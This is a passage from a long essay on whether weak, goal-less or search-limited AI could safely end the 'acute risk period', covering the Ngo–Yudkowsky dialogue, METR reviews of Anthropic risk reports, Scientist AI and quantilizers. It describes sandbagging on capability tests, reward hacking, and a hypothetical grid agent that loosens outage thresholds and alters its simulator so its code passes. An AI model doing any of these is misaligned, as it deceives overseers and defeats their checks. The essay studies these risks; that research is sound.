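Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined later instalments of the dialogue, published "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" in June 2022, two weeks after "AGI Ruin". He thinks the search for *P* is a mistake. He argues that aligned AI systems can make unaligned AI less dangerous by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up the "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise have used to grow explosively. No single contribution has to be pivotal. On this view, AI doesn't have to reach a minimum level of capability to be useful, and each improvement in AI adds some safety.

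Christiano also expects the useful systems to come first. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so before any AI can design nanotechnology there will have been AIs that did something slightly less impressive. He expects AI to improve itself much as human researchers improve AI now and to get better at it gradually. He sees little reason to expect runaway self-improvement before AIs can make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment. If he is right, developers will have a lot of help from systems that can't yet overpower anyone.

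Yudkowsky's argument about rivals still needs an answer, since useful contributions don't stop a reckless developer who ignores them. Christiano's answer seems to be the point about free energy. By the time that developer builds a dangerous system, other AIs would already have patched the insecure computers, taken the profitable trades and strengthened the defences. This could work, but only if defenders stay ahead everywhere for as long as anyone can build such a system. If a single attack can succeed against a well-defended world, gradual help doesn't end the acute risk period, and somebody has to make that attack impossible.

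He gives only limited support to weak pivotal acts. The helpful systems he describes are safe because they are aligned, not because they are weak. He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that there may not be much time between weak AI systems and very strong ones. But he thinks people can learn something about alignment before that try, which makes a system below *S* valuable even if it can't come close to performing a pivotal act.

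### Safe, and strong enough to matter

Yudkowsky generally answers proposals for weaker AI by saying that safety alone is easy, and that the hard part is finding a system that is safe and also does something that matters. Late in the first session, Ngo described an AI scientist that loses track of what it is doing after a week or so, and Yudkowsky asked, "But what is it we do with the intelligence thus weakened?" He added that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock.

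Ngo didn't have much of an answer. He said he had so far proposed alignment research without being very specific. He expected people to first use such systems to create wealth and advance science, in a world that would take AGI much more seriously. At the end of the session, he said he ought to think more about which pivotal acts he would be willing to defend.

Yudkowsky's question is fair, and most proposals for weak AI don't answer it. But he won't name his own act either, so neither side of the dialogue would help a developer judge whether a particular system was strong enough.

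### Weakness as a safety argument in 2026

The other threshold now matters in practice, because companies and outside evaluators have to judge whether real systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, argues that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models is low. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that severe misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the damage.

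Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July 2026 was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

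On METR's reading, then, the models were safe more or less because they were too weak to do serious harm. Good alignment training might carry over to the next model, but this weakness will diminish if developers succeed in making that model more capable, which is their purpose in building it. Anthropic's risk ratings have risen, as one would expect. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the rating was still "very low" in February 2026 and had risen to "low" by August. The ratings alone don't show how much of the change came from stronger models.

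A developer who relies on weakness for passive safety also has to show that the model's abilities stay below some limit, and passing a test only shows that a model can do at least that much. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, but couldn't get one without more hard tasks. It fell back on the general trend and a little extra information from Anthropic, and judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

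It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed even an explicit threshold. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Nobody has written down a threshold for passive safety in comparable detail. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a period of months.

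A model with bad goals would also have a reason to do worse on these tests than it could, a behaviour known as sandbagging, which Anthropic lists among the threats it considers. The report also names as limitations that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. To trust a low score, evaluators need some assurance that the model was trying. Relying on low scores to show that a system is passively safe is therefore circular, because the appeal of such a system was that nobody would need to know what it wanted.

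If METR's best guess is right, *S* was still above Anthropic's models in July 2026, at least under the conditions in which the company ran them. *P* was evidently above them too, since they hadn't ended the acute risk period. Any usable gap must therefore lie at a higher level of capability, and a developer looking for it would have to keep building stronger systems with no reliable way to tell when one had passed the safe ceiling.

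## Does an AI that only writes plans escape the danger of one that acts on goals?

An AI could be very capable but weak in agency. It would solve problems that no human can, but have no goals of its own about the world. If such a system is possible, developers could build it well above the pivotal floor and worry less about the safe ceiling, because an AI without goals has no reason to attack anyone. The usual example is an AI that writes plans and leaves people to decide whether to follow them.

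Even if the idea works, it doesn't quite provide passive safety. Unlike a sponge, a brilliant planner is harmless only if it really lacks goals, and somebody has to get its inner workings right to ensure that.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for such a system in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" (2012), a critique of MIRI under its old name. He complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then performs that action, whereas a tool shows it to the user, along with the alternatives and their likely effects. Google Maps, for example, is a tool. It plans routes far better than a person can, but the driver can ignore the route or ask for another. Karnofsky thought that much more advanced AI could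 work the same way.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that even if tools are safer, they are under pressure to become agents. Part of the pressure is economic, since a trading program that has to wait for a person to approve each trade will lose money to one that doesn't. The rest comes from learning, since a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a question will get more out of the same computing power. People who only want better answers therefore have a reason to let their tool make these choices.

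The spread of coding agents supports the economic argument, but a project that wants to end the acute risk period doesn't need its tool to outsell those agents. The tool only has to be good enough and finish before someone else's agent destroys the world. Gwern's point about learning is more troubling, because it suggests that a pure tool might not be good enough. However, he uses "agent" so broadly that it includes a program that chooses which part of a photograph to examine next, even though the program has no goals about anything outside the photograph. Training a system to make many such choices might eventually give it goals about the world, but the essay doesn't establish that it would.

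### Ngo's planner

Karnofsky's tool differs from an agent in what happens after it finds an answer. When Ngo revived the idea in 2021, he was more interested in what a system learns from training. He told Yudkowsky that an AI that has mostly learned to make predictions would by default lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. He cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a fair amount of reasoning without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised a vast number of shallow patterns, and he suspected that larger models of the same kind would not become true AGI. Language models have since advanced much further than that remark suggests, but they aren't a clean test of Ngo's idea because developers now also train them with rewards for getting results.

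Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 8 September, three days after their first session. Ngo began with the visual cortex, which does something impressive, recognising objects, by matching patterns, apparently without searching for actions that would lead to a good result. Yudkowsky more or less agreed, but remarked that no animal is only a visual cortex. A cat also has to catch the mouse, and it can find movements that achieve this from many different starting positions.

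Ngo then suggested an AI that makes much better plans than any human but "just writes them down for humans to look at" instead of carrying them out. Yudkowsky asked, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans that humans look at?" If the plans are any good, something has selected them for what would happen if people followed them. He also doubted that the human readers would add much protection. When an AI designs a nanomachine, it makes no obvious difference, he said, whether the AI sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. This argument is convincing for a DNA sequence, which nobody can evaluate by reading it, but less so for a plan whose steps an expert can follow.

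### The outcome pump

Earlier in the session, Yudkowsky had tried to get Ngo to stop picturing a mind by describing a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. Ngo recognised this as similar to the "outcome pump", a device from Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007). The user of an outcome pump specifies an outcome, and the pump keeps resetting time until that outcome happens. In the essay, a user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the pump to get her far away from it, and the gas main explodes and throws her body clear.

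The pump is dangerous because it achieves the specified outcome by whatever route works, even though it has no beliefs, drives or model of itself. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the danger comes from a search being strong and effective, however it works inside. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a strong enough search for paperclips will find it.

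The thought experiment shows that something without a mind can be dangerous. It shows less about Ngo's planner, because the pump makes its outcome happen, while a written plan does nothing until somebody follows it. The pump also has almost unlimited optimization power, far more than any planner people could build. Developers can still learn from it that removing an AI's own goals doesn't make it safe if its search stays strong enough. Whether they can also limit the search is a separate problem.

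### Planning for a world that isn't real

Ngo expected Yudkowsky to object that training a planner on people's ratings of its plans would teach it to write plans that get high ratings, whether or not they were good. Yudkowsky set that problem aside and assumed the training had gone exactly as intended. He argued that the planner would still produce plans that steer a complicated world towards a chosen outcome, so asking for one that isn't consequentialist was like asking for "nonwet water". In his view, the consequentialism is in the work of producing such plans, and it would still be there if a time machine did that work.

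Ngo tried to distinguish a consequentialist plan from the system that produces it. Suppose the planner receives a description of an imaginary situation, such as an epidemic in a made-up country, and returns a plan that would end it. The plan is consequentialist because it would achieve its goal in that country, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the real world. In his notes on the session, Ngo wrote that such a system does consequentialist reasoning "without itself being a consequentialist".

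Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and said that such a planner would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he doubted that training on hypothetical problems would reliably produce a system that cared only about hypothetical problems, since evolution selected humans for leaving descendants without making that their explicit aim. A plan that would kill or manipulate its readers in the imaginary world might also do so in the real one. Finally, anybody could enter a description of the real world as the "hypothetical" situation, and the same planner would then produce plans for the real world.

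Soares, the moderator, predicted that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but said that the planner was only "one line of outer shell command away" from doing both. Coding agents partly support his claim, because the loop of code that runs a model's commands is short, although developers also train the models for this work. A careful project could still leave the loop out. The planner would then be weak only because of how it was deployed, and only as long as nobody careless or malicious obtained a copy.

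Ngo next suggested that training might lead the planner to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanotechnology would be lethal even if it spent only 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that the fraction would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought.

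He also offered to write a perfectly safe planner, a one-line program that prints an instruction for Richard to save the world. His point was that the danger comes from how hard a plan is to find. People could already have found an easy plan themselves. To find one that is hard, the AI has to understand many complicated things and steer through them accurately, and the plan could be deadly if the AI was steering towards a slightly wrong outcome.

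This dilemma doesn't cover plans that are hard to find but easy to check, as many mathematical proofs are. A plan that has to work in the open world would be much harder to check. In notes written a few days later, Soares imagined a plan for founding a company that would succeed almost every time, no matter who followed it. To be that reliable, it would need ways of dealing with whatever went wrong, such as methods for finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weaknesses. Soares thought such a plan would be alarming wherever it came from. People want a pivotal plan to overcome every obstacle except a human who decides to stop it, which he considered a very unnatural thing to ask for.

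### Would most working plans be hostile?

Raemon thought that even careful readers were missing Yudkowsky's point, and tried to explain it in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. They imagine asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. The oracle is honest, and its developers have done their best to make it interpretable. Wentworth's argument runs roughly as follows:

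1. Almost none of the possible plans for curing cancer would work.
2. Most of those that would work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any goal.
3. Most ways of acquiring power are hostile to human values, which are complicated and take many bits to specify.
4. An oracle that returns a working plan will therefore probably return a hostile one, even though it has no wish to hurt anybody.

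Raemon argues that if the researchers read the plans to throw out the hostile ones, they might not recognise which plans were hostile, and would have to read a great many before finding a good one. For example, if it takes 20 extra bits to specify that a plan is friendly, only about one working plan in a million will be.

The fourth step depends on how the oracle chooses a plan. It follows if the oracle picks at random from all the plans that would work, but a real system wouldn't do that. A language model mostly suggests the sort of plan that people write, and people who write about curing cancer tend to suggest grants and clinical trials. The relevant calculation is

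odds that a working plan is hostile = (hostile plans proposed ÷ ordinary plans proposed) × (success rate of hostile plans ÷ success rate of ordinary plans)

Suppose that one in every thousand plans the oracle considers is hostile, that one in ten of the hostile plans would work, and that the oracle returns one of the working plans at random. The risk then depends on how often ordinary plans work:

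| Share of ordinary plans that would work | Chance that the returned plan is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 99% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the argument is weak for tasks that ordinary plans often accomplish and strong for tasks at which they nearly always fail. A pivotal act is presumably the second kind of task, since nobody has an ordinary plan that works. Training can improve the odds by making hostile proposals rarer. If only one proposal in a million were hostile, the 50 per cent in the middle row would fall to about 0.1 per cent. But Raemon worries that an oracle trained to give reasonable-looking plans might just give plans whose hostile parts are harder to see.

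Ngo replied under the post by applying the same argument to tasks ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, and pointed out that it plainly fails for chess. One commenter doubted this, suggesting that an oracle looking for the plan *most likely* to win might tell its user to ask the grandmaster about his recent trip to Madrid, hinting at an affair to frighten him into losing. Blackmail would protect the user against accidents that good chess moves can't prevent. Ngo answered that highly agentic methods may do a task better, but aren't necessary for doing it very well. If so, the danger depends largely on whether the oracle stops when it has found a good enough plan.

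A single plan may also not be enough. The 2024 report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* considers projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. Such work keeps meeting obstacles that nobody could have listed beforehand, so an AI that can do it must work out new strategies as it goes and recognise which of them lead towards the goal. The report concludes that this AI would be approximately consequentialist, meaning that its behaviour would be well described as taking actions to achieve an outcome.

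That conclusion seems right for an AI that runs the whole project. But scientists who go back to an oracle after every setback can also deal with new obstacles, and the oracle doesn't have to pursue anything between questions. Soares anticipated this in his notes, arguing that people and an AI who keep replanning together are still steering towards an outcome. That is true, but in this case people see each new plan before anyone acts on it, and can stop.

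### Scientist AI

The most detailed recent proposal for a capable AI without goals is Scientist AI, which a team led by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most such disasters. Scientist AI is supposed to keep the intelligence, have no goal-directedness, and be able only to state probabilities.

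A system is goal-directed in their sense if it has made an arbitrary choice to favour one outcome over another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs is not goal-directed if it is scored only on the accuracy of its probabilities, but it acquires a preference if its designer counts mistakes about cats twice as heavily. The outcome pump has no mind, but it is also goal-directed by this definition because the user's wish gives it an outcome to favour. A system can therefore become goal-directed through the question it is asked as well as through its training.

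The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. An *inference machine* estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is correct, averaged over those theories. For example, a doctor might ask how likely a patient is to recover after taking a certain drug. If several theories fit the evidence but disagree about the drug, the estimate should reflect that uncertainty.

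Bengio and his team also do not want the system to pick up human motives by imitating human writing. When a person writes a claim, the system records as fact only that someone wrote it. Possible explanations include that the claim is true, that the person was lying, or that the person was mistaken. The system can therefore learn about lying without acquiring a motive to lie.

Training compares the system's answers with a fixed set of data and adjusts only its internal parameters. It never rewards an answer for what happens after someone reads it. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next. Users can ask the system about a world it doesn't influence, for example by having it assume that its answer will be deleted unread. This matters for a question like who will win an election, because a published forecast could change the result. However, a forecast made on that assumption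 may be wrong if everyone reads it.

Scientist AI has a lot in common with Ngo's hypothetical planner, but the hypothetical world it reasons about is usually the real world without its own answer. Yudkowsky's objection about giving the planner the real world as its hypothetical therefore applies directly to Scientist AI. The hope for safety rests mostly on asking it for probabilities instead of plans.

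### How agency could come back

Bengio and colleagues consider several ways in which the design might develop agency. An AI that tried to maximise its accuracy over the long run would have a reason to make the world more predictable, which is why they insist on a fixed objective. A forecast may also come true because it is published. If predicting that a bank will fail would cause it to fail, and predicting that it won't would prevent the failure, an AI that can choose between the two forecasts can choose the outcome.

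A similar freedom arises when a question contradicts what the system knows. The probability of Y given X is

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) ÷ P(X)

If X is impossible, both quantities on the right are zero and the ratio has no value. Training then can't penalise any answer, so something hidden in the system could use the answer to influence people. The proposed remedy is to detect such questions and refuse to answer them.

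The system might also adopt a theory with a hidden agenda. The team consider this unlikely, because the design favours short theories. Ten extra bits would cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and a real agenda would need many more. This can be true even if Wentworth is right that power-seeking is simple and friendliness complicated. Adding a scheme to take over the world doesn't help a theory explain the data, but extra power may greatly help a plan for a very hard task, so hidden agendas may be common among plans even if they are rare among theories.

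The Scientist AI paper concedes that if people ask the system for plans of action, the dangers of goal-seeking could return even though nobody has given it a reward. Picking plans that are likely to succeed might be much the same as maximising a reward, and a difficult goal might push the system towards loopholes in its safety rules. The paper also warns that a user could build an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. Four years earlier, Yudkowsky had given Ngo much the same warning about an AI that only writes plans. The paper proposes having a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm that each answer could do and block the risky ones, with laws and treaties to deal with people who remove the block.

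### What LawZero has done since

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which described Scientist AI as still under construction in November 2026. So far the results are mostly theory, with some experiments on existing models. In one experiment, LawZero found that language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Some kinds of disturbance are typical of training, so a model might use them to work out whether it is being trained. A system meant to have no idea of its own situation should not be able to do that.

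The main theoretical result is a safety argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It concerns the part of the system that estimates probabilities, the Predictor, and limits the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Among randomly generated Predictors that fit the training data equally well, some share would be dangerous. *R* is the largest such share at any level of fit, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is instead a billion, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

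Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a great catastrophe would take many wrong answers that fit together. The Predictor would have to keep underestimating the harm in one dangerous step after another, and its errors would have to remain consistent with a cover story. They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. That makes sense for deliberate rewards, but training could also favour dangerous Predictors by accident, through some property that happens to go with fitting the data. The theorem shows only that the risk is small if *C* and *R* are small. It doesn't show that they would be small in a real training run. Nobody can yet check this on the full system, because the team have specified what the step for separating claims from facts must do but haven't supplied a finished method for doing it.

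They exclude several problems from the guarantee, including misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of any agent built around the Predictor. They also admit that some of the system's knowledge might be impossible to express in words. In principle, the system could contain a hidden optimizer that gives sensible explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety, though they expect this to require the same rare pattern of coordinated errors.

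In the nearer term, LawZero aims to use the Predictor to supervise agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates what the patch would do, and fixed rules then determine whether to allow it, ask a human or block it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that such a filter can't reliably stop every harmful request to a more powerful AI, and that a trustworthy filter of equal capability would seem to leave little reason to use the untrusted AI. Gwern's economic argument suggests that people would use it anyway because they want an AI that can install the patch, which the Predictor can't do.

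Such a supervisor protects only the developers who choose to install it, so it wouldn't stop a reckless rival. The team's other proposed uses, speeding up science and helping to design a safe superintelligence, come closer to a pivotal act. Yudkowsky had considered something similar in 2021, when Ngo suggested an AI that does science only on data it had no part in producing. He agreed that this might be less dangerous than ordinary science, but replied, "There is no pivotal act which uses only that cognitive capability." Scientist AI would go a little further, since it would also propose experiments, favouring those likely to provide the most evidence about which theory is right. People would still have to turn the results into something that stops every other project, and asking Scientist AI how to do that would mean asking it for a plan.

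## Can the strength of an AI's search be limited without losing the result?

The outcome pump's thorough search makes it dangerous, so one remedy is to search less. An AI could stop at the first plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. It would then be weak in optimization power, which Yudkowsky measures in bits. Such an AI could be safe even if it knew a great deal, and perhaps even if it had bad goals, as long as it never searched hard enough to find the deadly plans. But a pivotal act is also hard to find, so a limit strict enough to exclude the deadly plans may exclude the useful ones too.

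### Why a harder search can give a worse result

Nobody can write down everything they want from a plan, so an AI searches for plans that do well on a proxy, such as the points in a game or the score from a model trained on human ratings. A decent proxy correlates with what people want among ordinary plans, but the correlation can fail for extraordinary ones. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites an AI that learned to maximize its points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without ever completing the race.

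Suppose one plan in a million is an exploit of this kind, with a higher score than any honest plan. An AI that considers 100 random plans and picks the highest-scoring one has about a 0.01 per cent chance of choosing an exploit. If it considers ten million plans from the same pool, scored the same way, it is almost certain to choose one.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes four ways it can happen, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization:

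- *Regressional*: the proxy is noisy, so the top scorers are partly lucky. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will be disappointed by the tallest.
- *Causal*: the proxy accompanies the result without producing it. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
- *Extremal*: a hard search reaches unfamiliar cases, where the proxy and the aim no longer go together.
- *Adversarial*: something intelligent manipulates the proxy on purpose.

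Noise alone does little damage. If the noise and the true quality are both normally distributed and have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real, and a harder search still helps. The extremal and adversarial cases are worse because they may cause no visible problems while the search is weak. A developer who finds nothing wrong with a weak search has therefore learned little about what a stronger one would do.

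### Over-optimization in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 models could be optimized against a proxy before the proxy failed. Developers commonly train language models against a reward model, which is trained on human choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Checking the results with people would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against each proxy and scored them with the gold model.

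They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead alters the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, the gold score at first rose along with the proxy score and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. This is over-optimization. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed a simple curve:

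gain in gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the selected answers differ from those the model would normally give. The coefficient *α* reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and *β* how quickly pursuing it starts to hurt. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*, so going twice as far as the best stopping point removes the whole benefit. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000, which is about 16 bits of selection.

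Bigger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not make over-optimization worse, and both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to limit an AI's search without limiting its knowledge, although the two models are small and close in size by today's standards.

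More recent work has related the safe amount of search to the amount of human feedback. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The law closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because of the logarithm, feedback is an expensive way to make a hard search safe. Each extra bit of search needs about twice as many comparisons to support it. To double the gain, a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

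Another approach is to stop the search when results peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect proxy must eventually make the real result worse, and offers a method for choosing the stopping point. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on school mathematics problems also rose and then fell as models drew more samples, but kept improving when the researchers marked down answers unlike those the model typically gives. Researchers can see when performance starts to drop on school problems because the answers are known. Nobody could find the peak that way for a pivotal act, which people may get to attempt only once.

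In all these experiments, the worst outcome is a bad answer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when over-optimization would be catastrophic. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns rewards for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

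Under the paper's assumptions, simple or random behaviour is safe, but an AI that fully maximizes a fixed score for outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The paper also proves "Goldilocks' Law", which states that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some moderate degree of optimization do better than the uninformed baseline. The theorem doesn't establish how much better. The improvement could be tiny, whereas a weak pivotal act needs a very large one. The main proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one doesn't help the AI predict the value of another. This is a harsher condition than the AI would face in real life.

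### The quantilizer

In "Quantilizers" (2016), Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed an exact recipe for searching moderately. It starts from a *base distribution*, for example all the plans that a person might propose, weighted by how likely a person would be to propose them. A quantilizer then does the following:

1. It ranks the plans by their expected score.
2. It discards all but the top fraction *q*, such as the top 1 per cent.
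3. It picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

The quantilizer imitates people when *q* is 1, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that picks the highest-scoring plan anyone might propose.

Taylor's guarantee has a short proof. Let *γ*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* in the base distribution, *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and *c*(*a*) the harm it would do, which is never less than zero. The plans that survive the second step had a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. Discarded plans get zero, and a plan on the boundary may keep only part of its share. For every plan, therefore,

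*Q*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*)/*q*

Multiplying both sides by the harm *c*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the base distribution

MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) explains that picking a plan from the top 10 per cent does at most ten times as much harm on average as picking from the base distribution, and picking from the top 1 per cent does at most a hundred times as much. The worst case is when all the harmful plans are among the top scorers.

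The proof doesn't depend on the score being good, so the harm would stay within the bound even if a careless or malicious designer had written the score. This comes closer to passive safety than most AI designs do, because it doesn't require good goals. However, the guarantee applies only if the system actually works this way. A neural network that has learned to produce moderate-looking plans might be doing something quite different inside.

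Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee. The chance of picking a given plan is at most *n* times its chance in a single draw, because a plan must be drawn to be picked. The usual safeguard in training is a penalty on KL divergence from a base model, which reinforcement learning from human feedback already includes, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* points out. This safeguard is weaker because KL divergence is an average over all answers, so it can stay moderate while one rare answer becomes common. Suppose catastrophic answers have a one-in-a-billion chance under the base model. Picking the best of 60,000 answers can raise this to at most 0.006 per cent, but a trained model with the same KL divergence could in principle give a catastrophic answer half the time.

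Taylor also proved that if developers cap how much more likely any plan can become than it was in the base distribution, no method gets a better expected score than a quantilizer. The practical evidence is thinner. Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, with human play as the base distribution and a deliberately flawed score. AIs trained to maximize the score gamed it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than those AIs. A quantilizer that kept the top 1 per cent also clearly beat plain imitation of human play in one game, controlling a hopping robot, but in the other two the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

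### A plan that works one time in a million

Suppose that one in 2²⁰ (about one in a million) of the plans people might propose would end the acute risk period, and that the score ranks all of these above the rest. To be sure of picking one, a quantilizer has to choose only from the top 1/2²⁰ of plans, which takes 20 bits of selection. The bound then allows the risk of catastrophe to grow by a factor of up to 1,048,576.

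If an ordinary plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance for the selected plan is at most about 0.1 per cent. Many people would accept that risk to end the acute risk period. If an ordinary plan has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, the bound is about 105, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

| Share of ordinary plans that would succeed | Selection needed | Bound if 1 ordinary plan in a billion is catastrophic | Bound if 1 in 10,000 is catastrophic |
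|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 10 bits | 0.0001% | about 10% |
| 1 in 2²⁰ (about a million) | 20 bits | about 0.1% | no limit |
| 1 in 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 30 bits | no limit | no limit |

In each row, *q* is the share of ordinary plans that would succeed, so the bound can also be written as

chance of catastrophe ≤ share of ordinary plans that are catastrophic ÷ share that succeed

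How many bits of search are safe depends on how rare catastrophes are, relative to successes, among the plans people propose. If catastrophes are much rarer, a quantilizer can safely search very hard. They may well be much rarer among plans for curing a disease. This is far less clear for plans to stop every AI project in the world, since the human plans that would work might mostly involve war, sabotage or seizing power.

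Yudkowsky holds that the AI must do things people could not have worked out for themselves, which makes the problem worse. If he means that no person would ever propose a working plan, such plans have zero probability in the base distribution, and a quantilizer based on human plans will never pick one at any setting. If he means only that working plans are extremely rare, a quantilizer could find one, but the bound is useful only if catastrophic plans are known to be even rarer. Showing by trial alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one plan in a billion is catastrophic would take about three billion trials without a catastrophe.

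Splitting the work into steps that each use weaker selection doesn't avoid this problem. If a project involves ten decisions and the AI chooses each time from the top quarter of ordinary options, each decision takes 2 bits and the whole project takes 20. That could multiply the risk by as much as 4^10, which is again 1,048,576. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

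Carey's LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* gives two conditions for the guarantee to apply to a real task. Outperforming humans by some small factor must be enough, and people must convey everything important through either the score or their own example. Carey hoped that some potentially pivotal tasks would qualify but left the question open. A task that requires a millionfold improvement would not qualify, so the most likely candidates are tasks that people already come fairly close to achieving.

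### Capability dials

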